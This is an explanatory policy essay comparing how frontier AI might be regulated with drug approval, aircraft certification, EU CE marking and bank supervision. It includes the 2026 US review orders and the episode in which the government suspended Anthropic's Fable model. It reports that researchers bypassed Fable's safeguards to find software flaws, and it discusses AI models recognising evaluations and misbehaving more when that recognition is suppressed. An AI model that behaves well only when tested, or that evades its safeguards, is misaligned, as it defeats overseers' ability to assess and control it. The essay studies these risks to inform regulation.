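A deeper problem is uncertainty about what could go wrong. Drug regulators know that many medicines strain the liver, and they know how to measure the damage and how often to expect it. With AI, experts may be able to list possible disasters but not say how likely they are, and there may be some that nobody has thought of. Testers tend to look for dangers they have already imagined. For example, the stress tests that financial regulators ran before the 2008 crisis did not include a large enough fall in house prices. An AI model might also behave better during a test than in use.

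To save time, drug regulators often rely on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement expected to predict the outcome patients care about, such as tumour size instead of survival. The prediction is sometimes wrong. In the 1980s, doctors prescribed encainide and flecainide to heart patients because the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats, which can be a warning of sudden death. In a later large trial, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on a placebo. Tests of AI models also rely on substitutes, such as an attack on a simulated network, but researchers cannot run a trial to find out how well these predict a real catastrophe.

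Harm from AI may also spread further than harm from a drug. A bad medicine mainly injures the people who take it, whereas a model that helped someone build a contagious weapon could kill people who never used it. Laboratories in countries with weaker rules could create the same danger. Carpenter and Ezell therefore think common international standards matter much more for AI than for medicines.

Requiring government approval before a frontier model is released may be feasible. Training such a model takes so much computing power that governments might detect unregistered projects through data centres, and high costs may keep the number of developers manageable. Regulators could meanwhile learn what to measure through lighter rules, such as registration and incident reporting. Drug regulation took most of a century to develop, alongside advances in statistics and pharmacology. Competition between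 countries need not weaken standards. Europe's drug rules were once looser than America's but became stricter over time.

Carpenter and Ezell admit that, under this gradual approach, the worst AI harms might occur before regulators have learned enough. Congress was able to correct its drug laws after 1937 and 1961 because the disasters of those years, though terrible, did not threaten society as a whole.

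### What else the FDA does

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the power of large technology companies, focuses more on the information that the FDA makes companies produce than on the agency's veto. Companies must document their work, and the agency publishes much of what it learns, along with its own analysis, which sometimes contradicts the company's. This has helped create a field of expertise outside the drug companies. The institute wants AI developers to keep similar records, which outside auditors and law enforcement could also examine. It recognises that start-ups may fear revealing their secrets to bigger competitors, and suggests that officials might publish assessments of a product without the underlying documents.

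The institute also wants regulators to judge benefits and dangers together, as the FDA does. Companies often talk about what AI could achieve in general without making a specific, testable claim. In the example above, the $100 million a day is as much a guess as the 2 per cent chance of danger. Regulators could ask a developer that wants a quick decision for evidence of the benefit that would be lost through delay.

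Drug safety also depends on people outside the agency. Doctors have a professional duty to their patients, and insurers can refuse to pay for a medicine. AI has few equivalents of these checks, and the institute points out that the people most affected by a system are often not its users, as when an employer uses it to judge staff. The institute's recommendations cover many ordinary harms as well as catastrophic ones. For catastrophic risks, the proposals on documentation seem the most useful, because they would help even if Congress never gave an agency the power to block a release.

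### American attempts in 2026

In September 2025, US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would have required developers to take part in a federal evaluation programme before using advanced models in commerce (Nextgov, *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market*, 2025). The White House became interested in the idea after Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026. In May, Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said the administration was studying an order requiring advanced AI to be "proven safe", and compared this with the FDA's review of drugs. According to Castro's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, later softened the message, saying that the goal was to support innovation.

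President Trump cancelled the 21 May signing of an AI executive order, saying he did not want to endanger America's lead over China. PPC Land reports that a draft published by Politico the next day included a 90-day review, and that industry figures including David Sacks had objected. Trump signed a version with a 30-day review on 2 June. Cutting the review by two-thirds is a substantial change, although Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, called the two texts nearly identical.

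The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) covers only models with advanced abilities in cyberattack and defence. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models qualify. Developers can then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners, which may happen well before public release. The order explicitly rules out making this process a compulsory licence. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has also proposed a 30-day review, run by an industry-funded standards body.

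Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute called the order a step in the right direction but warned that the government could use the NSA director's discretion against companies it was fighting, such as Anthropic (O'Brien 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*). Ten days later, the government took action against Anthropic under export control law rather than the order.

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners for defensive work. On 12 June, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using either version, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both versions for everyone.

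Officials had learned that researchers at Amazon could get around Fable's safeguards and make it identify software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that weaker models, including some from competitors, could find the same flaws. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also blocked more harmless requests. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

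If Anthropic's account is right, this was a false rejection, but the company had an interest in saying so. The government has not published its order (Just Security, *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*), so outsiders cannot check its reasons. The administration was already in a bitter dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models. In *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, Kahn (2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former administration official, as saying he could not tell whether the motive was hostility to the company or extreme caution about national security.

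The case also supports Carpenter and Ezell's concern about measurement. The industry had no agreed way to judge how serious a method of bypassing safeguards was. Anthropic and several other companies have since begun drafting one, which would consider how much a method adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to find and use. Without a shared standard of this kind, officials have no consistent basis for deciding when to block a model.

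OpenAI also initially limited GPT-5.6 to approved partners at the government's request (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). In August, the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026) gave the administration 30 days to explain what standards and public process it used for such restrictions. By September, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would let the government block unsafe models but also override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

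Of the three bills now before Congress, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced around the start of December, comes closest to drug approval because it would require a licence for each advanced model. Independent organisations would test the models, and stronger state laws would stay in place. Hashim and colleagues contrast it with the SAFE AI Act, under which government evaluators would test models before internal use as well as before release. This matters because a licence required only for release would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face.

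### Objections to an approval system

The Cato Institute argues that the Fable episode turned a voluntary review into a "licensing system in disguise". Companies did not know what standard they had to meet or what the government might do if they failed. The institute also dislikes formal licensing, which it expects to lead to capture and political favouritism. But it considers the informal version worse in some ways, because a formal regulator would have to publish reasons and hear appeals. It wants Congress to set clear limits. Anthropic asked for something similar in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), saying that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process based on technical facts.

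Politics could still affect the decision under a law with published criteria. In 2011, the US health secretary overruled the FDA when it wanted to let girls of any age buy an emergency contraceptive without a prescription. But the FDA's scientific findings were on record, and in 2013 a federal judge used them to strike down the secretary's decision as politically motivated. Anthropic had no comparable record to take to court and had to negotiate in private.

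Castro, writing for the Center for Data Innovation, objects to any government approval requirement. He compares AI models to publications, which Americans can generally release without asking the government. American courts have treated some computer code as protected speech, so his objection could be a serious problem for a vague law. A narrower law might survive. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court said that film censors had to act quickly and go to court if they wanted to ban a film. A short review of whether a model can break into computer networks, with a right of appeal, would be easier to defend than a general power to decide which models are acceptable.

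Castro also fears delay, noting that safety reviews of new aircraft take five to nine years. None of the federal plans in May and June called for reviews nearly that long, but a developer that released six covered models a year and waited 30 days for each would still spend 180 days waiting. The delay would be shorter if officials tested a model while the company was still doing its own tests, as they did with Fable's safeguards in the weeks before its launch.

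Castro's strongest point is that American approval would not stop foreign developers from publishing the weights of similar models. A review can still be useful if it gives defenders time to prepare. The June order would let hospitals, banks and other selected organisations use a powerful model early to find and fix flaws in their own systems. Castro thinks repairing insecure software matters more than holding back AI, and he wants more money for the Commerce Department's testing centre. A month's head start would help with those repairs even if officials never rejected a model, but it would do much less against biological weapons, because a software update cannot protect against them.

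## Certification against technical standards

Aviation regulators require manufacturers to meet detailed technical standards, and infer from compliance that an aircraft is safe enough. They can't measure failure rates directly, as drug regulators can by having thousands of patients take a medicine, because the failures they want to prevent are too rare to show up in any affordable test. European regulators use standards in a similar way for products from toys to medical devices, and the EU's AI Act extends that system to some uses of AI.

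### How an aircraft design gets certified

To sell a new airliner in the United States, a manufacturer needs a type certificate, which is the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) approval of the design. The company and the agency first settle the certification basis, the list of rules that the design must satisfy. It normally consists of the rules in force when the company applied, plus special conditions for features that those rules do not cover. The company then proposes how it will show that the design meets each rule, perhaps by a calculation, a ground test or a flight test.

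Engineers also assess how the failure of each aircraft function would affect the aircraft, the passengers and the crew. The worse the effect, the rarer the failure must be. The hazard classes and probabilities in the table below come from the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024). The last two columns show the matching levels of DO-178C, the industry standard for aircraft software, and the number of objectives in each level, according to Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools.

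| Class of failure | Typical effect | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour | Software level | Objectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | D | 26 |
| Major | Passengers in distress or injured, crew less efficient | 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million | B | 69 |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion | A | 71 |

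British regulators devised the one-in-a-billion figure for Concorde, the supersonic airliner. They wanted the combined chance of all catastrophic system failures to stay below 1 in 10 million per flight hour, but checking every hazard against a shared total proved impractical. So they assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 ways to fail catastrophically and gave each an equal share:

10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹

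The target therefore applies to each kind of catastrophic failure, not to the whole aircraft. The FAA does not regard it as a goal for the accident rate, and meeting it is not enough if experience shows that the failure can happen. With narrow exceptions, the aircraft must also be designed so that no single fault can cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that fault is.

Engineers reach such tiny probabilities by multiplying larger ones. In one of the FAA's worked examples, an accident requires two faults at once. One occurs about once in 10 million hours, so the chance of it on a 2.5-hour flight is 1 in 4 million. The other is invisible to the crew and occurs about once in 250,000 hours. Mechanics check for it every 1,000 hours, so the chance that it is present can reach 4 in 1,000. Multiplying the two gives one in a billion. The design still fails, because the FAA limits the chance that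 a hidden fault of this kind is present to 1 in 1,000. The limit reduces the risk that an aircraft flies for weeks in a condition where one more fault would cause an accident.

The multiplication is also valid only if the faults are independent. A fire or a leaking pipe might disable both systems at once, so engineers have to search for possible shared causes.

This arithmetic does not work for software. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* explains that software does not wear out. A bug is present in every copy from the first day, so installing a second copy as a backup gives no protection against it. Having different teams write separate versions helps less than one might hope, because nobody can show that the versions would fail independently.

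DO-178C sets objectives for how companies develop aircraft software, including reviewing the requirements, tracing them through to the code and running tests that exercise the code's structure. At Level A, the strictest level, someone independent has to check 33 of the 71 objectives. In *AC 20-115D* (2017), the FAA asks companies to meet every objective for their software's level, but the agency can choose to stay out of much of the process.

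Aviation software has an excellent safety record, but it is hard to know how much of that is due to the standard. NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway, in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, found little compelling evidence that such standards work. Careful developers might have written good software anyway, and airlines also learn from reports of near misses. The standard may still give regulators leverage to demand a safer design. But most of its objectives concern whether software meets its requirements, and software that does so can still be dangerous if the requirements are wrong.

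### Why nobody tests for one in a billion

Suppose that a system has the same chance of failure, p, in every hour, and that it has run for n hours without failing. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95 per cent confidence, set this chance to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. To show that p is below one in a billion, a manufacturer would need 3 billion hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years for one aircraft. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying day and night would need over 340 years. Any change to the software would restart the count.

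The method remains impractical even if programmers fix bugs as they find them. Butler and Finelli used data from an experiment in which a program still failed on 98 per cent of inputs after one repair, but on fewer than 0.1 per cent after six. If that trend continued, programmers would have to fix 23 bugs before the program was reliable enough to control an aircraft, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

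*The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood) likewise finds that scientists can justify only relatively modest claims. There are exceptions. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, where a company that merely follows a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system receiving one input a month would need only 16 days of testing if each test took a tenth of a second. The obstacle is testing time, which might seem a smaller problem for AI because a developer can run thousands of copies of a model at once.

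If a model completes 3,000 test runs without doing anything harmful, the formula gives an upper limit on its failure rate of 3 ÷ 3,000, or 0.1 per cent. That still allows 10,000 failures in ten million uses. To lower the limit to one failure in ten million uses, the developer would need 30 million harmless runs. This may be practical for short answers but would be much harder for tasks that take an AI agent hours. A person or another program also has to judge every result, and Butler and Finelli warn that checking an answer often takes longer than producing it.

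The formula also assumes that real use resembles the test, which is unlikely when people are trying to misuse a model. An attacker keeps rewording a request until it works, rather than sending requests at random. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites research in which small formatting changes that kept the meaning made leading models switch between refusing and answering harmful requests 5 to 20 per cent of the time. A model that refused 3,000 requests in one format might therefore answer some of them in another.

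Levy and Perl nevertheless want to apply aviation's numerical approach to AI. A public authority would set an acceptable probability of failure and the range of conditions in which it applied. Testers would then sample the system's behaviour and calculate an upper limit on its failure rate, without needing access to its internal workings. On aircraft collision-avoidance networks of about 300 artificial neurons, the estimates came within 1 per cent of the exact answer. The method looks promising for a car's automatic braking, where people can agree on what counts as a failure. It is less suited to frontier AI, because it excludes deliberate attacks and relies on a statistical assumption that does not always hold for language models.

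Even aviation has not finished adapting its standards to software that learns from data. In 2021, the European aviation regulator published its first usable guidance on machine learning, which covered the least autonomous systems. *A cross-regional review of AI safety regulations in the commercial aviation industry* (Barr and Imroz, 2025) reports that the regulator planned to publish guidance for fully autonomous systems in 2028.

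### What the FAA did not see in the Boeing 737 MAX

Levy and Perl write that no commercial aircraft has crashed because of a failure in software certified under DO-178. This is true only if failure is defined narrowly. In October 2018, a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, and in March 2019 another 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia. The two accidents killed 346 people. In both, a faulty sensor indicated that the aircraft's nose was too high, and a program called MCAS repeatedly pushed it down, as Boeing had designed it to do in response to such a reading.

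Boeing added MCAS, a flight-control function, because the 737 MAX's larger engines changed how the aircraft handled. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. Boeing classed an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major" rather than catastrophic, assuming that pilots would recognise the problem and react within about four seconds. One of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and described the result as catastrophic. If Boeing had classed the failure as catastrophic, the rule that no single fault may cause such a failure would have ruled out the design.

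The FAA had delegated most of the compliance checking to authorised Boeing employees. During development, Boeing made MCAS more powerful and extended it to lower speeds, but the FAA engineers who needed to know did not get a full account of the change. The Department of Transportation's internal watchdog, the OIG, found that the FAA did not completely understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. Business Jet Traveler reports that one of the authorised employees raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016 but did not pass them on to the FAA. Most pilots had never heard of MCAS, because Boeing had persuaded the FAA to leave it out of their manual.

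The FAA approved the MAX in 2017 by amending a certificate from 1967, so parts of the design did not have to meet the latest rules. Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, took this as evidence that the system itself was broken and accused the FAA of succumbing to regulatory capture. The Republican-led Senate Commerce Committee was also critical, finding that Boeing had improperly influenced the FAA's simulator tests of pilots' reactions while the agency was deciding whether the MAX could fly again.

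The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed in December 2020, requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems that can act on the flight controls without a pilot's command. It also requires the agency to approve the individual employees who work on its behalf, and forbids managers from interfering with these employees. In 2024 guidance, the FAA told companies to document failures and the time pilots would need to respond. The FAA took over the final inspection and certification of each new MAX in 2019, but in September 2025 it let Boeing resume this work in alternate weeks. According to the inspector general, a recommendation to update the rule on modified versions of old designs is still unfinished.

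Like the FAA, a regulator of frontier AI would be tempted to delegate certification work to the developer's staff because they know the model best. The 737 MAX case suggests that those staff would need direct contact with the regulator, and that the developer should have to report late changes to anyone who had relied on an earlier description. The rule on modified designs is also relevant because developers often build a new model on top of an old one. A light review of the differences could miss a danger that comes from combining old and new parts.

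### CE marks and fraudulent breast implants

For many products, European law sets only essential requirements, for example that a toy must not endanger a child's health. Private standards bodies then work out the technical details in harmonised standards. Once the European Commission has published a reference to a standard in the EU's official journal, the law presumes that a product meeting the standard complies with the requirements the standard covers. The manufacturer signs a declaration and puts the letters CE on the product.

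Manufacturers of most goods check their own products. Riskier products, such as pacemakers, need an assessment by a notified body, a private organisation that a national government has judged competent. The manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body, creating the same conflict of interest as in company audits.

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, exposed the limits of this system. For years, it filled most of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel described in its paperwork. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had approved the design documents and regularly inspected the company's quality system. The inspectors announced their visits in advance, and PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone before they arrived. French officials discovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons noticed that the implants ruptured unusually often. By then, about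 300,000 women around the world had received them.

PIP's purchase records could have revealed that it was buying far too little medical gel for the number of implants it sold. But in 2017, the EU's highest court ruled that the law had required notified bodies to examine business records, test the devices or make surprise visits only if they had evidence that something was wrong. The EU passed a new medical devices law that year, which requires unannounced inspections at least once every five years and tests on samples.

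An AI developer could similarly deceive an assessor by submitting one version of a model for testing and selling another. Routine updates could create the same mismatch without any fraud, so an assessor would have to keep checking that customers were getting the version it had tested.

### Where the EU AI Act relies on developers

The AI Act applies the product safety system to "high-risk" AI, which it defines mainly by purpose. Examples include software that ranks job applicants or controls part of a power grid. Providers must meet essential requirements, such as accuracy and human oversight, and can rely on harmonised standards once these exist. Most providers may assess their own systems. Notified bodies mainly assess some biometric systems and AI inside products that already require their assessment, such as many medical devices. Levy and Perl cite the legal scholar Martin Ebers's criticism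 that providers will largely certify themselves.

Most of these duties were due to apply in August 2026, but the standards were late. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the duties until 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and policing, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

General-purpose models need no CE mark and no assessment by a notified body. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) explains that the Act judges the systemic risk of these models by their capabilities rather than their intended use. Besides the threshold of 10²⁵ operations, the Commission can consider a model's autonomy, its performance on tests and whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

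The developer of such a model must document it, test it for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks and protect it against theft. A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes how to do this. The Code is voluntary, but following it is the simplest way to show compliance while there are no harmonised standards for these models. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Under that chapter, developers write a safety framework, set their own acceptable level of risk and send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model. In aviation, by contrast, the regulator sets the acceptable level. Levy and Perl point out that no major AI law or framework gives a numerical limit for acceptable risk.

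The duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. It can now demand documents, test a model itself, and order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the market. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models that were on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. These powers let the AI Office check what developers tell it, as TÜV Rheinland rarely did at PIP. But the Office's staff still start from the developer's account of the risks, and they will need enough expertise to notice what is missing.

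### Products that recognise a test

Between 2009 and 2015, Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software designed to cheat emissions tests. When the software detected signs of a laboratory test, such as wheels turning while the steering wheel stayed still, it switched the emission controls fully on. On the road, some of the cars produced up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide as American law allowed. Researchers at West Virginia University discovered the higher emissions in 2014, when they drove the cars with measuring equipment on board. The EU now requires road tests as well as laboratory tests.

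Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software to detect tests, but an AI model can learn to recognise them without anyone intending it, because it learns from huge amounts of text and test scenarios often look artificial. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked how likely each was to be a test. For a randomly chosen pair of one test and one real conversation, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would give the test the higher score about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people.

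Recognising a test matters only if the model then behaves differently, and there is some evidence that this happens. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that its researchers had suppressed patterns of internal activity associated with recognising tests in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and that the model then misbehaved more often in some tests. In February 2026, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, examined an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo found no flagrant misbehaviour, but the model's output mentioned the possibility of a test so often that Apollo thought it could learn little about the model's real tendencies without much more work.

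A model's ability to recognise tests is a more serious problem for certification than a shortage of test runs. If a model recognises the tests, 3 million harmless runs are no more informative than 3,000, because they all show only how it behaves when tested. Testers can make scenarios more realistic, for example by building them from records of real use, and researchers can look for signs of test recognition inside the model. Monitoring the model in real use is the closest equivalent to testing a car on the road. It works well for frequent, minor misbehaviour, but it could detect a single catastrophic act too late to prevent the harm.

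### Arguing that a system is safe enough

Where no numerical standard exists, regulators in several industries ask for a safety case. *Explicate '78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018) describes a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil platforms since the 1990s, after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people.

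A developer might use a safety case to argue that its AI model could not give a novice meaningful help in making a biological weapon. The evidence would include test results, perhaps from trials in which novices used the model. The developer would explain why those results should hold in real use, and would have to state its assumptions, for instance that testers drew out the model's full abilities and that nobody would steal the weights. A critic could then challenge any part of the case. Kierans and colleagues think developers can borrow the method from nuclear power and other dangerous industries.

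In 2024, Clymer and colleagues set out several arguments that a safety case might use. The simplest is that the model is incapable of causing a catastrophe. As models improve, developers will have to argue instead that their safeguards would stop a capable model from doing harm, or that the model would behave well even without them. Those claims are much harder to support, particularly if the model can tell when it is being tested.

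Writing out an argument can expose gaps that are hard to see in a list of objectives. Holloway and Graydon reconstructed the safety case implicit in DO-178C and had difficulty seeing why meeting the objectives should justify the conclusion. They also found that the case depends heavily on a separate safety process and on the system requirements being right, which is where Boeing went wrong with MCAS.

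A safety case can be poor, especially when the people writing it have already decided that the system is safe. In 2006, a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire in the air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had recently completed a safety case for the Nimrod fleet, but had left about 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and another 30 per cent unclassified. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had been flying for 30 years. AI developers are similarly tempted to reason from the good record of earlier models, and they have a commercial reason to finish the safety case before a launch date.

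Regulators also have to decide when an argument is good enough, and without a numerical target two competent reviewers may disagree. One remedy is to pay a separate team to argue that the system is dangerous, and to give the regulator both arguments. Safety cases can also go out of date as quickly as audits. Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings state the conditions they depend on and lapse automatically when one of them no longer holds. If regulators applied this to safety cases, a major update or a new way to bypass the safeguards would suspend permission to use the model until the developer had repaired the argument.

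## Continuous supervision by resident examiners

Examiners inspect banks every year, and at the largest banks a team works year-round. Anthropic, OpenAI and some members of Congress now want outsiders to work inside AI companies in a similar way. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) cites the July attack on Hugging Face as a reason to do this.

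### How a bank examination works

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) divide federal bank supervision according to each bank's charter. By law, each bank must have a full on-site examination at least every 12 months, or every 18 months if it is small and healthy. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024), a study by the audit office of the US Congress, describes the process in detail.

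The examiners first decide which risks to look at and then ask the bank for documents. They can legally examine all of the bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. They read loan files, board minutes and internal audit reports. At a large bank, they review one subject at a time, such as cybersecurity or property lending, and usually send the bank a letter after each review.

They then rate the bank from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) on its capital, the quality of its assets, its management, its earnings, its liquidity (how easily it can raise cash) and its sensitivity to market risks such as rising interest rates. These ratings are known by their initials as CAMELS. Examiners also give the bank an overall rating, which they decide by judgement rather than by averaging the six. Tarullo, a Harvard law professor who used to lead the Federal Reserve's work on supervision, notes in *Is Bank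 Supervision Fit for Purpose?* that a bank with a poor rating pays more for deposit insurance and needs permission to change its directors or senior managers.

Examiners write up each problem as a finding, which the agencies usually call a "matter requiring attention". At the OCC, examiners must set out the problem, its cause, its possible consequences, and what the bank has to do, and ask the bank to commit to a date. Colleagues and lawyers challenge the draft before the bank sees it. If they drop a proposed finding about a large bank, someone must record why.

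The bank has 30 days to reply with a plan. Examiners check its progress every quarter and close the finding only when satisfied that the fix will last. Of the 6,775 findings that the OCC issued between January 2018 and May 2023, about 72 per cent closed within two years, but 12 per cent stayed open for more than four.

If the bank does too little, supervisors can escalate, often starting with an informal agreement in which the bank promises specific changes. Formal measures include fines, orders to stop a practice and the removal of managers. GAO describes a small bank that was expanding its financial technology business without managing the risks. The OCC raised several concerns in its annual report, went back about three months later and found two violations of the law. It made the bank submit a safety plan. By the next annual report, the bank had not followed the plan and was still growing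 aggressively, so the OCC moved to formal action.

### What secrecy and discretion achieve

Ratings and findings are confidential, with formal orders the main exception, and a bank may not reveal its own rating. If a bad rating became public, it could start a run on a bank that might otherwise have recovered. Secrecy also makes bankers more willing to hand over embarrassing documents, since competitors and shareholders' lawyers will not see them.

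Supervisors need discretion because nobody can directly observe what they are trying to control. Tarullo contrasts banking with pollution, where an inspector can measure what comes out of a chimney. No instrument measures a bank's chance of failure, so the rules cover things that officials can observe, such as capital, and banks find ways round them. For example, an early international rule required banks to hold capital against promises to lend for more than a year but not against shorter ones, so many banks made promises that lasted just under a year. Supervisors at the New York Fed could see this, but outsiders could not. Officials with discretion can respond before anyone rewrites the rule. AI regulators would need similar discretion, since test scores are also only an indirect measure of what they want to know.

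The drawback is that supervisors are harder to hold to account. Outsiders usually learn how supervisors handled a bank only after it has failed, when an inspector general investigates. They don't see the failures that supervisors prevented, or the unreasonable demands that a bank met quietly to avoid a quarrel. Even the heads of the agencies find it hard to tell how well their examiners are doing. Tarullo warns that when agency heads respond by standardising the work, they discourage examiners from using their own judgement, which is the main reason for having examiners.

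### Does supervision work?

Supervisors visit troubled banks more often, so a simple comparison would wrongly suggest that their visits cause failures. *Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) avoids this problem by using chance variation in scheduling.

State and federal officials take turns examining many small American banks. Earlier research found that federal examiners are stricter, giving the same bank worse ratings than state examiners do. When the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, some banks happened to be due for a federal examination in the next 18 months and others for a state one. The two groups had looked much alike until then. As the crisis grew, supervisors concentrated on the banks they had already identified as troubled, so a strict examination early in the crisis led to years of closer attention.

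Correia and colleagues followed about 3,600 banks until the end of 2013:

| Outcome | Effect of stricter supervision | Average for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a rating of 3 or worse | 9.5 percentage points higher | 21 per cent |
| Chance of a public enforcement action | 5.7 points higher | 18 per cent |
| Chance of failure | 3.2 points higher | 3.4 per cent |
| Time until closure, for banks that failed | 432 days shorter | 962 days after Lehman's failure |
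| Cost to the deposit insurance fund, for banks that failed | 9 points lower | 22 per cent of the bank's assets |

Stricter supervision led to more failures, but many of these banks were probably insolvent already. Lenient supervisors let such banks stay open, so the managers could gamble with insured deposits in the hope of recovering. Stricter supervision also made banks admit more losses and pay smaller dividends, which left them with more money to absorb further losses. However, they lent 5.8 per cent less, which can make a recession worse. The last two rows of the table are based on only 116 failed banks, and the estimated saving is imprecise. The results also may not apply to large banks, because the comparison left out any with more than $10 billion in assets.

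Supervision may also prevent failures if it starts early enough. In 1983, a regional office that oversaw savings institutions moved from Little Rock, Arkansas, to Dallas, and most of its supervisory staff did not go with it. The economists John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche found that the institutions it oversaw, which were then examined less often, took more risks and were more likely to fail than similar institutions elsewhere.

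Ratings predict bank failure well, but mostly when it is close. Of the banks that failed, 70 per cent had the worst possible rating in their last year. Further ahead, simple financial measures predicted failure better than the ratings did. The evidence for supervision is therefore strongest where officials act quickly on losses they can count. An AI supervisor would often have to act before a danger had caused any loss.

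### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) had quadrupled in size within a few years, largely on deposits from technology companies. Its deposits were 94 per cent uninsured, compared with about 45 per cent across the industry, so its customers had good reason to leave at the first sign of trouble. SVB put much of their money into long-term government-backed bonds. Its bonds had an average duration of 6.2 years, meaning that a rise of one percentage point in interest rates would cut their value by about 6.2 per cent, and in 2022 rates rose by several points. At the end of that year, SVB reported equity of $15 billion. If it had valued its bonds at market prices, the figure would have been minus $3 billion.

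SVB's reported capital was still well above the legal minimum, because only the largest banks had to deduct such losses. Supervisors are supposed to spot dangers that the rules miss, but SVB's examiners concentrated on the bank's procedures for managing liquidity and paid too little attention to how much cash it could raise. In July 2022, SVB fell short of a required cash buffer, and the examiners seem to have accepted its explanation that the shortfall was merely "operational". When SVB's own models gave worrying results, its managers changed the assumptions. The bank also had no chief risk officer for most of its last year.

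The examiners had found many other problems. When SVB failed, it had 31 open findings, about three times as many as similar banks. In its own review, published in April 2023, the Federal Reserve blamed SVB's managers first. It also concluded that supervisors had not understood how vulnerable the bank was becoming and had not made it fix the problems they did find. It partly blamed looser rules after 2018 and a shift in policy towards less assertive supervision. Officials had begun an informal enforcement action in July 2022 but had still not finished it eight months later.

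On 8 March 2023, SVB announced that it had lost $1.8 billion on bonds it had just sold. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and SVB told regulators to expect another $100 billion in withdrawals on 10 March. Regulators closed the bank that day.

GAO thinks a gap in the Federal Reserve's rules may have contributed to the delay. The Fed had published guidance on how to run a bank and manage its risks, but it cannot punish a bank simply for ignoring guidance. The OCC has had enforceable standards for large banks since 2014, and its examiners said these made it easier to escalate concerns. Fed officials replied that they already had the power to act against any unsafe practice, but they did not use it in time at SVB. GAO has also asked Congress to consider requiring regulators to act when a bank shows warning signs other than low capital, such as poor management or too much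 lending of one kind.

### The move towards material financial risks

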